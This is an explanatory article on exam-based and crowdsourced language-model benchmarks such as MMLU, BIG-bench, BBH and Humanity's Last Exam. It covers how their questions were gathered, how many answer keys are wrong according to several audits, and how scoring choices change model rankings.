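# Crowdsourced and Exam-Based Benchmarks for Language Models: What They Reveal and How Reliably They Are Scored

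## What a benchmark measures and the two ways of building one

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with rules for scoring the answers, that lets researchers compare models. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from very large collections of text, in a stage called pretraining, and acquire many abilities that nobody trained into them one by one. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and scientists and policymakers use them to judge how fast the technology is improving.

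Some benchmarks of general ability are exam-based, meaning their questions come from, or imitate, exams and practice questions for people. The best known is Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a 2020 test with four-option questions in 57 subjects. Others are crowdsourced, meaning many contributors submitted the tasks or questions. The best known of these is the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark (BIG-bench), a 2022 collection of 204 tasks from about 450 authors.

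### The parts of a benchmark

*In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), a survey of problems with benchmarks, defines a benchmark as one or more datasets, one or more metrics, and a way to aggregate the results. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the MMLU benchmark, illustrates its test with a high-school mathematics problem about invented units: if four daps equal seven yaps, and five yaps equal three baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. The answer is C, since 42 baps equal 70 yaps, and 70 yaps equal 40 daps.

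The question and its accepted answer form one item, and the accepted answers to all the items form the answer key. The key is part of the measuring instrument, so if it wrongly listed D here, a model that solved the problem correctly would lose the point.

The model receives each item inside a longer text called the prompt. In MMLU, the prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about the subject, followed by up to five solved examples, the new question, and the word "Answer:". Researchers call a prompt with solved examples few-shot and one without them zero-shot. Including five examples raised the MMLU score of the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, from about 37.7% to 43.9%.

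A benchmark also needs a metric, the rule that turns answers into a number. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest as the model's answer. Their metric is accuracy, the share of items on which that letter matches the key. A model that converts the units properly gets the same point as one that guesses C. With four options, guessing yields 25% on average, which is called the chance level, and GPT-3's 43.9% was about 19 points above it.

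An aggregate score reduces 14,079 test questions to one percentage. For GPT-3, that percentage combined subject scores ranging from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, barely above chance.

A benchmark is supposed to measure an ability, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, calls the phenomenon. The review treats the task and the metric as stand-ins for it. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match with the answer key. A claim about "reasoning" therefore depends on how those particular problems relate to reasoning, which accuracy alone cannot establish.

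### Reliability, construct validity, contamination and saturation

Reliability is how consistent a score stays when irrelevant details of the test change. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes three checks from psychological testing: repeating the same test, giving an equivalent test in different words, and seeing whether results are consistent across items that measure the same ability. Hendrycks and colleagues found a small example of unreliability in their own tests. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model they tested alongside GPT-3, lost several percentage points when they removed an end-of-text marker from its input, even though the marker had no bearing on the subjects being tested.

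Low reliability also limits how strongly a test's scores can correlate with anything else. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) shows that if scores from two sittings of a test correlate at only 0.40, their observed correlation with the real ability cannot exceed √0.40, or about 0.63, even if researchers could measure that ability without error. Random error in the scores hides part of the relationship. Established psychological tests for people commonly reach reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90.

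Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers or users say it does. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that no instrument measures a model's capability directly, as a ruler measures height. The evidence therefore has to be indirect. For example, scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with each other, and more strongly than they do with scores on tests of other abilities. Psychologists have worked out many such conditions. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), language model researchers often skip them and treat the score as the ability itself. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered at least some evidence of construct validity.

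Exams have a particular version of this problem because examiners design them for people. Bean and colleagues mention the AIME, an American mathematics competition taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model handles larger numbers. Similarly, someone who passes a medical exam can usually do basic arithmetic too, but that assumption rests on how people learn. It did not hold for GPT-3, which scored 47.4% in college medicine and 29.9% in elementary mathematics on MMLU.

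Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out, which inflates its score. Gevers and colleagues note that test material can enter during pretraining, during later fine-tuning (additional training on selected examples), or through updates based on user feedback. Reused exam questions carry an extra risk because many were online before they were used to test models.

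Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models score close together but low, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. By their measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. They distinguish saturation from human-level performance, since models can all outscore people and still differ clearly from one another. Saturation is not always a defect, because on a valid test it may mean that models have mastered the task.

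### GLUE and SuperGLUE

MMLU and BIG-bench came after models had caught up with people on the standard tests unexpectedly fast. In April 2018, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a set of nine English tasks with a single overall score. In one task the model decides whether a sentence is grammatical, in another whether a film review is positive, and in several whether one sentence follows from another. By early July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for people without special expertise.

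That overall score was a poor guide to what models understood. GLUE included a separate diagnostic set, which experts built to test specific features of language such as negation. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) reported in *SuperGLUE* that models reached 0.42 on this set, while people averaged 0.80, and that models did no better than chance on some features.

SuperGLUE, released in May 2019, was the same group's harder replacement for GLUE. The team kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and issued a public call for others, which drew about 30 proposals. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve but current systems could not. The final benchmark had eight tasks. Five months later, Google's T5 model scored 88.9, compared with 89.8 for humans, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). T5 beat people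 by a wide margin on two reading tasks but trailed them on two tasks where people scored 100%. The T5 team suspected that the metrics on the reading tasks favoured machine-made answers. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), a single model first passed the human average on 29 December 2020, with a score of 89.9.

Accounts of this period often say that models reached human level within about a year of each benchmark's release, which is roughly right. Models took about fifteen months on GLUE. On SuperGLUE, they came within a point of the human score in five months but took about nineteen to pass it.

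These results mattered because researchers had come to treat GLUE and SuperGLUE as general markers of progress in language understanding, as *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes. Hendrycks and colleagues instead concluded from the high scores that the tests must be missing important parts of language understanding, since models were still well below people in it overall.

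### Borrowing exams and inviting tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to test subjects that people must study. Models had been pretrained on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, yet existing benchmarks tested almost none of the specialised material in these sources. The newer tests of common sense, they observed, covered abilities that almost every child has. They therefore used freely available practice questions for graduate admission, medical licensing and similar exams. The multiple-choice format made scoring simple at a time when there was no agreed metric for free text. Using existing exams also provided data on human performance. For example, test-takers at the 95th percentile score around 87% on the US medical licensing exams. From such figures, the team estimated expert performance on the whole of MMLU at about 89.8%. The estimate is less precise than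 the decimal suggests, because they made an educated guess wherever an exam had no published figures.

BIG-bench's organisers invited researchers to submit tasks that they thought models would fail. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey that summarises the organisers' reasoning, lists three complaints about earlier benchmarks. They were useful only briefly, because researchers dropped them once models matched human performance. They tested narrow skills, often ones that models were already known to have, so they could not reveal unexpected abilities. And many relied on labels from people who were neither experts nor the task's authors. The open call was meant to address all three problems. New tasks could keep arriving, and specialists could contribute very small ones without organising a large labelling effort. Reviewers applied ten criteria. According to *Toward Next-Gen Language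 Models*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, these included that a task should make sense to humans and be "not solvable by memorizing the internet". The organisers also gave the tasks to human raters, who could search the web. No model of the time beat the best rater on any task, though the best model beat the average rater on some.

Most later work uses only a small part of this collection. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) consists of 23 tasks on which models then scored below the average human rater. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), BBH also excludes tasks that had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human baseline, or any metric other than multiple choice or exact match. Its crowdsourced tasks were therefore selected for difficulty and ease of scoring. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) write in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that BBH nonetheless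 became the de facto standard for testing general reasoning. Their benchmark, BBEH, replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one.

### Who wrote the items, and whether they resemble real use

Discussions of the two approaches often confuse who wrote the items (a small team, a body of examiners or a large group of contributors) with how closely the items resemble what people want from a model. BIG-bench is crowdsourced but only partly realistic. Some of its tasks are ordinary uses of language, such as working out dates from a description. Many others are puzzles, such as guessing a film from a string of emojis or finding the one move that wins a chess game. Kazemi and colleagues add that BBH's questions average about 700 characters, while practical problems typically involve far more text.

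Exams fall somewhere in between. Bean and colleagues sort tasks into complete real-world tasks, partially real ones, representative ones and constructed ones. Writing a working database query counts as complete, for example, and answering questions about a fictional conversation counts as constructed. They class exam-style science questions as representative. In one MMLU item, a 33-year-old man has low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, and the test-taker must choose which damaged vessel explains it. A surgeon might well see such a case, but would not be given four vessels to choose from. Complete real-world tasks are rare whoever writes the items, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed include them.

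Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is both crowdsourced and an exam, which shows most plainly that the two questions are separate. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. The organisers prohibited open-ended questions, and they describe the result as a test of structured academic problems rather than of open-ended research. BoolQ, one of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, has the reverse combination. It consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google for their own purposes, so the general public wrote the questions and they come from real use.

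| Benchmark | Who wrote the items | Resemblance to real use |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (part of SuperGLUE) | Google users, for their own purposes | High for the questions; each comes with a passage that contains the answer |
| MMLU | Mostly authors of exams, courses and textbooks | Partial: exam questions, some about realistic cases |
| BIG-bench | About 450 contributors | Mixed: everyday language tasks and many puzzles |
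| BBH | BIG-bench contributors, after filtering | Mixed: short language tasks and algorithmic puzzles |
| BBEH | A Google-led team, partly from earlier datasets | Low to mixed: longer inputs, many artificial puzzles |
| HLE | Nearly 1,000 subject experts | Partial: specialist exam questions |

"Crowdsourced" often refers to tasks done by paid workers on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, but the contributors to BIG-bench were largely researchers and those to HLE mostly academics. Akhtar and colleagues list BBH among expert-curated benchmarks and contrast it with crowdsourced ones. MMLU and BIG-bench differ in authorship, in the kind of task and in the expertise the items require, so a gap between a model's scores on the two cannot be attributed to crowdsourcing alone.

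## How the questions are collected and how many have wrong answers

MMLU takes its questions and answers from existing material, while BIG-bench and HLE use new ones written by contributors. Each method introduces its own kinds of mistake. For example, a question may lose a line when someone copies it from a web page, or an expert writing a new question may get the answer wrong.

### MMLU: copying from exams and textbooks

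Hendrycks and colleagues report that graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. They include practice questions for exams such as the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for graduate admission, questions from undergraduate courses, and questions meant for readers of Oxford University Press books.

The choice of the 57 subjects depended largely on which exams were available. Psychology, for instance, appears twice because it has exams at two levels. The high-school version has questions like those in Advanced Placement, a programme of university-level courses for American school pupils. The professional version uses practice questions for the psychologists' licensing exam. A few subjects are not based on exams. Some questions about everyday moral scenarios come from ETHICS, an earlier dataset that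 tests whether a model can predict widespread moral intuitions, and the Global Facts subject includes statistics on poverty in different countries.

Hendrycks and colleagues reserved five questions per subject as solved examples for the prompt and another 1,540 in total for choosing a model's settings. The rest became the test, with at least 100 questions in every subject, which they note is longer than most exams for people. Mistakes in the answer key still matter at that length, because in a subject with 100 questions, a model that answers every question correctly loses a percentage point for each mistake.

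A small group could cover law, medicine, physics and dozens of other fields without hiring a specialist in each because it copied questions that others had already written and answered. But the students had to fit material from many websites and documents into one format, with four options and a single correct letter. Some of the original questions had five options, so the students had to remove one. The team published little about how the students did this work, which makes it hard to trace a faulty question to the step that introduced the error.

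### BIG-bench and BBH: collecting tasks of every size

Authors from 132 institutions contributed to BIG-bench. They submitted whole tasks for review rather than single questions, so each group chose its own questions, answers and metric.

The answers to some tasks are therefore more reliable than others. A short program can compute the answer to a logic puzzle, so the answer key is unlikely to be wrong. When a task asks which film a string of emojis represents, the answer counted as correct is the film the contributor had in mind, though another might fit just as well.

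The accepted tasks also varied greatly in size and format, which made the collection awkward to use. Researchers can run all 57 MMLU subjects in the same way, but with BIG-bench they have to decide which tasks they can reasonably compare. BBH avoided much of this difficulty through its limits on subtasks, examples and metrics. Its minimum of 103 examples allowed for three solved examples in the prompt and 100 test questions.

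These rules made BBH easier to run, but they are poor measures of quality. The minimum size would exclude a specialist's set of 60 carefully checked questions but allow thousands of similar puzzles generated by a program. Small contributions from specialists, one of the attractions of the open call, were among the first to be removed.

The last step in selecting tasks for BBH removed those that models had already mastered, which left about 11% of the collection. This step considered only difficulty, so it removed even excellent tasks that the models of 2022 were good at and could keep mediocre ones they were bad at. Some tasks may also have stayed because of an unlucky run or an unsuitable prompt, in which case later models would score higher on them even without being much more capable. Because BBH was limited to tasks that were hard for models in 2022, a score on it is a poor guide to performance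 on the other 181 tasks.

Comparing models with human raters gave BBH some protection against wrong answers. If a task's answer key has many mistakes, people lose points on it too, which lowers the human average and makes the task less likely to qualify.

Other researchers have used different subsets of BIG-bench. Ye and colleagues (2023) kept 134 tasks when they studied how well a model's results on BIG-bench can be predicted. Two papers can therefore both report results "on BIG-bench" but have tested models on quite different tasks.

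### HLE: paying experts for questions that models fail

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, which organised HLE, offered contributors a prize pool of $500,000. They paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with a question in the final dataset could also become a co-author of the paper. The successful contributors came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries.

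Phan and colleagues first tested each submitted question on several of the leading models of the time. They discarded an exact-match question, which requires a short written answer, if any model got it right. Because models can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, they kept those questions only if the models did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 passed.

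People then reviewed those 13,000 questions in two rounds. In the first, reviewers trained by Scale AI, with graduate degrees in the relevant fields, scored each question against a fixed set of standards and suggested improvements to its author. In the second, the organisers and expert reviewers approved or rejected the best questions. This produced 2,700 public questions and a private set of similar difficulty, which the organisers can use to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public set.

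According to Phan and colleagues, reviewers did not have to confirm that an answer was correct if doing so would take more than five minutes. This is a large exemption, because a question that defeats the best models and requires years of specialist study will often take an expert much longer than that to solve. When a reviewer skipped the check, the main evidence for the answer was the contributor's word.

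After the release, the organisers paid members of the public to report errors. This programme ended on 21 March 2025, and Phan and colleagues removed every question that someone had correctly flagged. They also looked for questions that were hard only without a search engine, by testing models with and without web search and picking out the questions a model got right only when it could search. People then checked these and deleted the ones with easily found answers. The organisers replaced some of the deleted questions from a reserve and, on 3 April 2025, finalised the test at 2,500 questions.

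### How filtering against models selects wrong answers

HLE's first filter counted a model as wrong whenever its answer differed from the contributor's. Usually the model had made a mistake, but sometimes the contributor had. The filter kept both kinds of question. It also removed many questions with correct answer keys, because it rejected any question that a model solved.

HLE's own figures illustrate how strong this effect can be. Suppose, for illustration, that contributors gave the wrong answer to 3% of the 70,000 submissions, or 2,100 questions, and that no model gave the same wrong answers. All 2,100 would have passed the filter. Since only 13,000 questions passed in total, about 16% of them would have had wrong answers, more than five times the original rate. Human reviewers will have caught some of these errors. As long as every question with a wrong answer passes the filter, the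 error rate after filtering equals the original rate divided by the share of submissions that pass.

The share of questions with wrong answers therefore grows as models improve. A better model solves more of the sound questions, so fewer of them are kept, while the questions with wrong answers remain. Very hard tests built this way need stricter human checking than easy ones, but hard questions are also the slowest and most expensive to check.

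The prizes may have made the problem worse. A contributor with a wrong answer would see that no model gave the same answer and could reasonably conclude that the question was hard. The automatic filter would give no sign of the mistake. An independent expert could have caught it by solving the question without seeing the answer, but under the five-minute rule reviewers often did not have to do this.

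MMLU was built without such a filter. Its wrong answers come from other causes, and researchers can look for those errors without accounting for this kind of selection.

### How many MMLU questions are faulty

The largest manual check of MMLU is *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024). Fourteen experts examined 5,700 questions, 100 drawn at random from each of the 57 subjects. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, labels each question as sound or faulty.

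For each question, the experts first checked whether the question was clear, then whether the options were. If both were clear, they checked whether exactly one option was correct and whether it matched MMLU's answer key. They consulted the original source where they could find it.

Many of the errors came from copying. In college chemistry, some questions ran over several lines in the original, and part of the question became option A while the real option D was lost. In virology, the answer key was often wrong on simple questions, such as one about the description of a pandemic. In another virology question, the answer marked correct is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Gema and colleagues suspect that the answers were extracted incorrectly from the source, which was usually the textbook *Human Virology*.

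Other questions had lost the context needed to answer them. One econometrics item refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include it. The professional law questions are based on US law, but this isn't stated. A candidate in an American law exam would take that for granted, but a model given a single question may not infer this.

Some answers were doubtful for reasons unrelated to copying. In one formal logic item, "(F and L) and not C" is marked correct and "F and L and not C" incorrect, although the two mean the same thing. For a question in Global Facts about how corrupt Ethiopians considered their political parties in 2013, the experts found one reputable source that supported MMLU's answer and another that contradicted it.

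More than 9% of the 5,700 sampled questions were faulty. Gema and colleagues estimate the rate for the whole of MMLU at 6.49%. The two figures differ because the sample contains 100 questions from every subject, while the estimate for the full test weights each subject by its number of questions. The fault rate also varied widely by subject. It was 57% in virology and above 20% in logical fallacies and college chemistry.

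A question can be faulty even if its answer key is correct. Around 30% of the virology questions had a wrong answer in the key, around 15% were unclear, and a few had more than one correct option. A capable model can often still get the point on an unclear question by choosing the most natural reading.

The experts did not always agree on what counted as a fault. Gema and colleagues had three people label the same questions in five subjects and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa for whether a question had any fault was 1 in formal logic, but only 0.64 in human sexuality and 0.67 in virology. Fourteen people covered 57 subjects, so many were probably judging questions outside their speciality. The estimate of 6.49% is therefore less exact than it looks, though it would take a very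 different standard to bring it close to zero.

Gema and colleagues also report that removing the faulty questions changes which models rank highest. Their clearest example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It scored 57% on all the virology questions, eighth among the ten models they compared. On the sound questions alone it scored 93% and tied for first. This shows how badly a faulty answer key can understate a model's accuracy. The result is weaker evidence about which model is best, because only 43 sound virology questions remained in the sample. The ten models' scores correspond to between 37 and 40 correct answers, so only three questions separate first place from last.

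Faulty questions cannot explain another of their results. In human sexuality, GPT-4 scored 91% on all questions but only 43% on those without errors. Even if it had matched the answer key on every faulty question, at least 84% of the questions would have to be faulty to produce that drop, and in virology, the worst subject, 57% were. The scores on all questions came from HELM, a separate project that tests many models, so the drop more likely comes from a difference in how the two groups ran the test.

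In professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues see this as a possible sign that the models had memorised MMLU's answers. The law results could also have arisen without memorisation, because a model that assumes US law will agree with the answer key even when the question fails to say which law applies.

### How many HLE questions are faulty

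Checking HLE is much harder, since its questions are meant to be difficult even for specialists. The best-known audit is by FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents that search the scientific literature. It tried its agents on HLE's chemistry and biology questions, noticed that some official answers looked wrong, and assembled a team of experts to investigate. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the team combined human review with AI analysis and later released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

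FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the text-only questions in these subjects. It blamed the incentive to write questions that models could not answer. The finding is consistent with the arithmetic of the filter, but the audit did not test that explanation directly, for example by comparing questions before and after filtering.

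An answer can also contradict published research without being wrong, because papers disagree with each other and some are mistaken. HLE's organisers checked a similar set of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. When one expert's disagreement was enough to count an answer as wrong, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. Much of the gap between the two groups' estimates therefore seems to come from how many experts have to object.

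These rates should not be applied to the whole test. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of HLE, while mathematics makes up 41%. A mathematician can often tell whether an answer is right by working through the problem, but the answer to a biology question may depend on which experiments one believes.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a smaller check of physics questions. For a study of how models reason, it selected text-only HLE physics problems that required several steps and had a short exact answer. Of the 99 examined closely, 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. The study also later dropped 11 questions, some because the problem contradicted itself or did not make physical sense. Three of these described imaginary universes too loosely to have a single correct answer. The sample leaves out questions that only require recalling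 a fact, so the 16% rate applies to physics problems of this type.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these audits to cover all 2,500 questions. The team works at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Outside experts separately judged each question, its answer and the contributor's explanation. Several leading models also made eight attempts at each question, so that the team could see where their answers consistently differed from the answer key. Alibaba's own experts then decided which questions to accept.

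They accepted 668 questions without changes and judged another 1,143 faulty but repairable. For each of the faulty questions, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, with instructions to preserve what the question was meant to test, and a final group chose between the corrections or combined them. The remaining 689 questions were classed as uncertain.

More than 27% of HLE may be sound. A repair could change a question's wording or explanation, not just its answer, and reviewers could mark a question uncertain because they lacked the expertise to judge it. Zhai and colleagues repaired only questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could reliably agree, and treated questions from other fields cautiously.

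Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised test than on the original. They gained 30 to 40 points on the questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. If the whole improvement came from those questions, they would make up very roughly 18% to 33% of the test, which is consistent with the audits of individual subjects.

The reviewers used models' answers to help find and repair mistakes, and then measured how well models did on the repaired test. This risks circularity, because if the reviewers sometimes accepted a wrong answer from a confident model, the new key would favour models. Having human experts make the final decisions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

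| Audit | Questions examined | What counted as a fault | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gema and colleagues, MMLU | 5,700, drawn at random within each subject | Unclear wording or options, wrong key, or no single correct option | Over 9% of the sample; an estimated 6.49% of MMLU |
| FutureHouse, HLE | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | About 29% |
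| HLE's organisers | A set from biology, chemistry and health | Experts dispute the answer | About 18%, or 25% if one expert is enough |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, HLE | 99 physics problems with several steps | Answer incorrect or physically impossible | 16% |
| Zhai and colleagues, HLE | All 2,500 | Any repairable fault, including in the explanation | 46% repaired; a further 28% uncertain |

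Most of the audits were slow because they relied on people. Gema and colleagues tried several ways of using language models to detect MMLU's errors automatically and concluded that this was difficult. Zhai and colleagues found that a model's confidence in its answers was strongly associated with whether a question contained an error. A reviewer with limited time could use such signals to decide which questions to check first.

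### What wrong answers do to a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 60 of them, or 6%, which is close to the estimate for MMLU. A model that answers every question correctly will match the key on the other 940 and score 94%. It could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

Real models sometimes give the incorrect answer that the key marks as correct. They may guess, share the question writer's misconception, or have seen the test during training. This can change which model ranks first, as the following example shows.

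| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 940 sound questions | 910 | 890 |
| Matches the key on the 60 wrong ones | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 913 | 920 |
| Reported score | 91.3% | 92.0% |

Model A is better because it answers 20 more of the sound questions correctly, but Model B has the higher score. If Model B had memorised part of the test, its lead would come entirely from repeating mistakes in the answer key.

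Such effects matter little when scores are far apart. The choice of key on 60 questions can move a score by at most 6 points, which is much less than the gap between GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU and a model at 80%. Leading models now score above 90%, where a difference of one or two points is smaller than the uncertainty from the key. For MMLU, 94% is only an approximate limit, because the 6.49% includes unclear questions that a good model can still get right.

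The same reasoning explains why HLE's errors attracted so little notice at first. When the best models scored 8%, a key with 18% wrong answers would have lowered their scores by less than two points. A perfect model could score at most 82% with the same key.

Published margins of error do not account for wrong answers in the answer key. On Scale AI's leaderboard for HLE, the highest score in autumn 2026 was 54.80%, plus or minus 1.94 points. That margin reflects only the uncertainty from using a sample of 2,500 questions out of all those the organisers could have asked, and it would be just as narrow if a fifth of the answers in the key were wrong.

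### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

Wrong answers limit how high models can score on HLE, and its organisers call this limit the "noise ceiling". To prepare for models reaching it, they started HLE-Rolling, a version they keep correcting with their own checks and comments from outside experts. In the edition of 17 September 2026, Phan and colleagues also replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had held back.

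A test that keeps changing is more accurate but harder to use for comparisons over time. If a model scores five points higher on the September edition than an older model did on the spring edition, some of the difference may come from corrected answers, and the harder questions may have hidden some real improvement. A fair comparison requires running both models on the same edition.

On 22 September 2026, the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, replaced the original HLE with it in its overall index in October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first on HLE-Diamond with 68%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but only 58% and 50%, respectively, on the knowledge questions.

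Models may score lower on knowledge questions because they are worse at recalling facts than at working out answers. But some of the gap could come from errors that remain in the answer key, which are hardest to detect in knowledge questions because nobody can check an obscure fact by redoing a calculation. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

High scores do, however, limit how much of the answer key can be wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, a later Anthropic model, scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond. Unless the model matched some wrong answers, at most 19.8% of the key can be wrong. A more precise estimate would require experts to solve a random sample of the 1,000 questions without seeing the official answers.

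## How a model's answer becomes a score

Even with a perfect answer key, researchers have to decide what counts as a model's answer. For a multiple-choice question, they can compare the probabilities the model gives to the option letters or to the full text of each option, or they can let it write an explanation and look for a letter in it. The same model can get quite different scores on the same questions depending on the method.

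### Comparing letters or option texts

In the original MMLU procedure, Hendrycks and colleagues count the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's answer, without having it write one. They do this even if some other word is more probable than all four letters. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts and ranks open models, gives the example of a model whose most probable next word is "Zygote". The model still gets the point if the correct letter is more probable than the other three. The solved examples in the prompt make such cases rarer by showing that a letter should come next.

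*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) also describes two ways to compare the option texts. In the cloze format, the model sees only the question, and the software computes how probable each option's text is as a continuation. In the hybrid format, the prompt also lists the options, but without letters.

The probability of an option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes), which puts long options at a disadvantage. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has six tokens with a probability of 0.7 each. The products are 0.25 and about 0.12, so the short option scores higher, although each token of the long one was more likely. Adjusting for length reverses the result. Researchers may also adjust for how probable an option is without the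 question, so that common phrases gain no advantage. Each adjustment can change which option counts as the model's answer.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, scored three sizes of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model on MMLU by letter and by option text. The 1-billion-parameter model got 25% by letter and 27% by text, the 7-billion model 26% and 32%, and the 70-billion model 68% and 65%. The 7-billion model's letter score was close to the 25% expected from guessing, but its higher text score suggests that it could identify some correct answers without being able to match them to their letters. The team checked this with artificial questions that could be answered without any knowledge, by picking the option that contained a given token. Only the largest model did better than chance.

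A low score by letter can therefore mean that a model has not learned how multiple-choice questions work. This may be part of the reason the three smaller versions of GPT-3 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested all scored within about a point of 25%.

### One model, three MMLU scores

Hugging Face investigated after users noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B model scored much lower on its leaderboard than in Meta's paper. It ran three programs on the same MMLU questions: the original code, Stanford's HELM, and the January 2023 version of the Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The original code compares the probabilities of the four letters. HELM requires the model to produce the right letter, so "Zygote" would be marked wrong. The Harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both the letter and the text after it. The prompts also differed slightly.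 For example, the Harness left out the line announcing the subject.

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower in the Harness than with the original code, and went from almost 8 points ahead of Falcon-40B to behind it. The weakest model in the table gained 7 points. Chinchilla showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, since including the option text in the comparison helped a weak model and hurt a strong one. The original code and HELM, which both depend on the answer letter, agreed to within about a point on these five models. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the Harness to match the original procedure.

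Qian and colleagues found an even larger effect on rankings. They scored six small Norwegian models, which differed only in their training data, with two reasonable setups. In one, the software compared option texts and counted correct answers. In the other, it compared letters and recorded the probability of the correct one. About 12 of the 15 pairs of models switched order between setups, and the model that ranked first in one ranked last in the other. The setups also adjusted and averaged scores differently, so the choice between letters and texts cannot explain the whole reversal. Across their experiments, the cloze format gave more useful results for small models, while letters became more competitive as models grew.

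### Finding the letter in a written explanation

Companies often don't reveal the probabilities their closed models assign to possible answers, and comparing probabilities doesn't let a model work through the problem first. Many evaluations therefore let the model write out its reasoning and use a program to find the final answer in the text.

The effect of reasoning before answering depends on the questions. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Compared with answering directly, reasoning first raised GPT-4o's score from 87.2% to 88.7% on the original MMLU and from 53.5% to 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. For Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, reasoning lowered the score by 3.9 points on MMLU and raised it by 3.9 points on MMLU-Pro.

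Wang and colleagues' program extracts the answer by looking for a letter after the phrase "answer is" and, failing that, after "Answer:". If neither search works, it picks an option at random, so a model that rambles or stops early still gets about one in ten of these questions right when there are ten options. This matters little for strong models. Wang and colleagues reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes and attributed 5% to the model selecting no answer and 1% to the program failing to extract the answer. Together, these would account for less than two points of GPT-4o's overall score.

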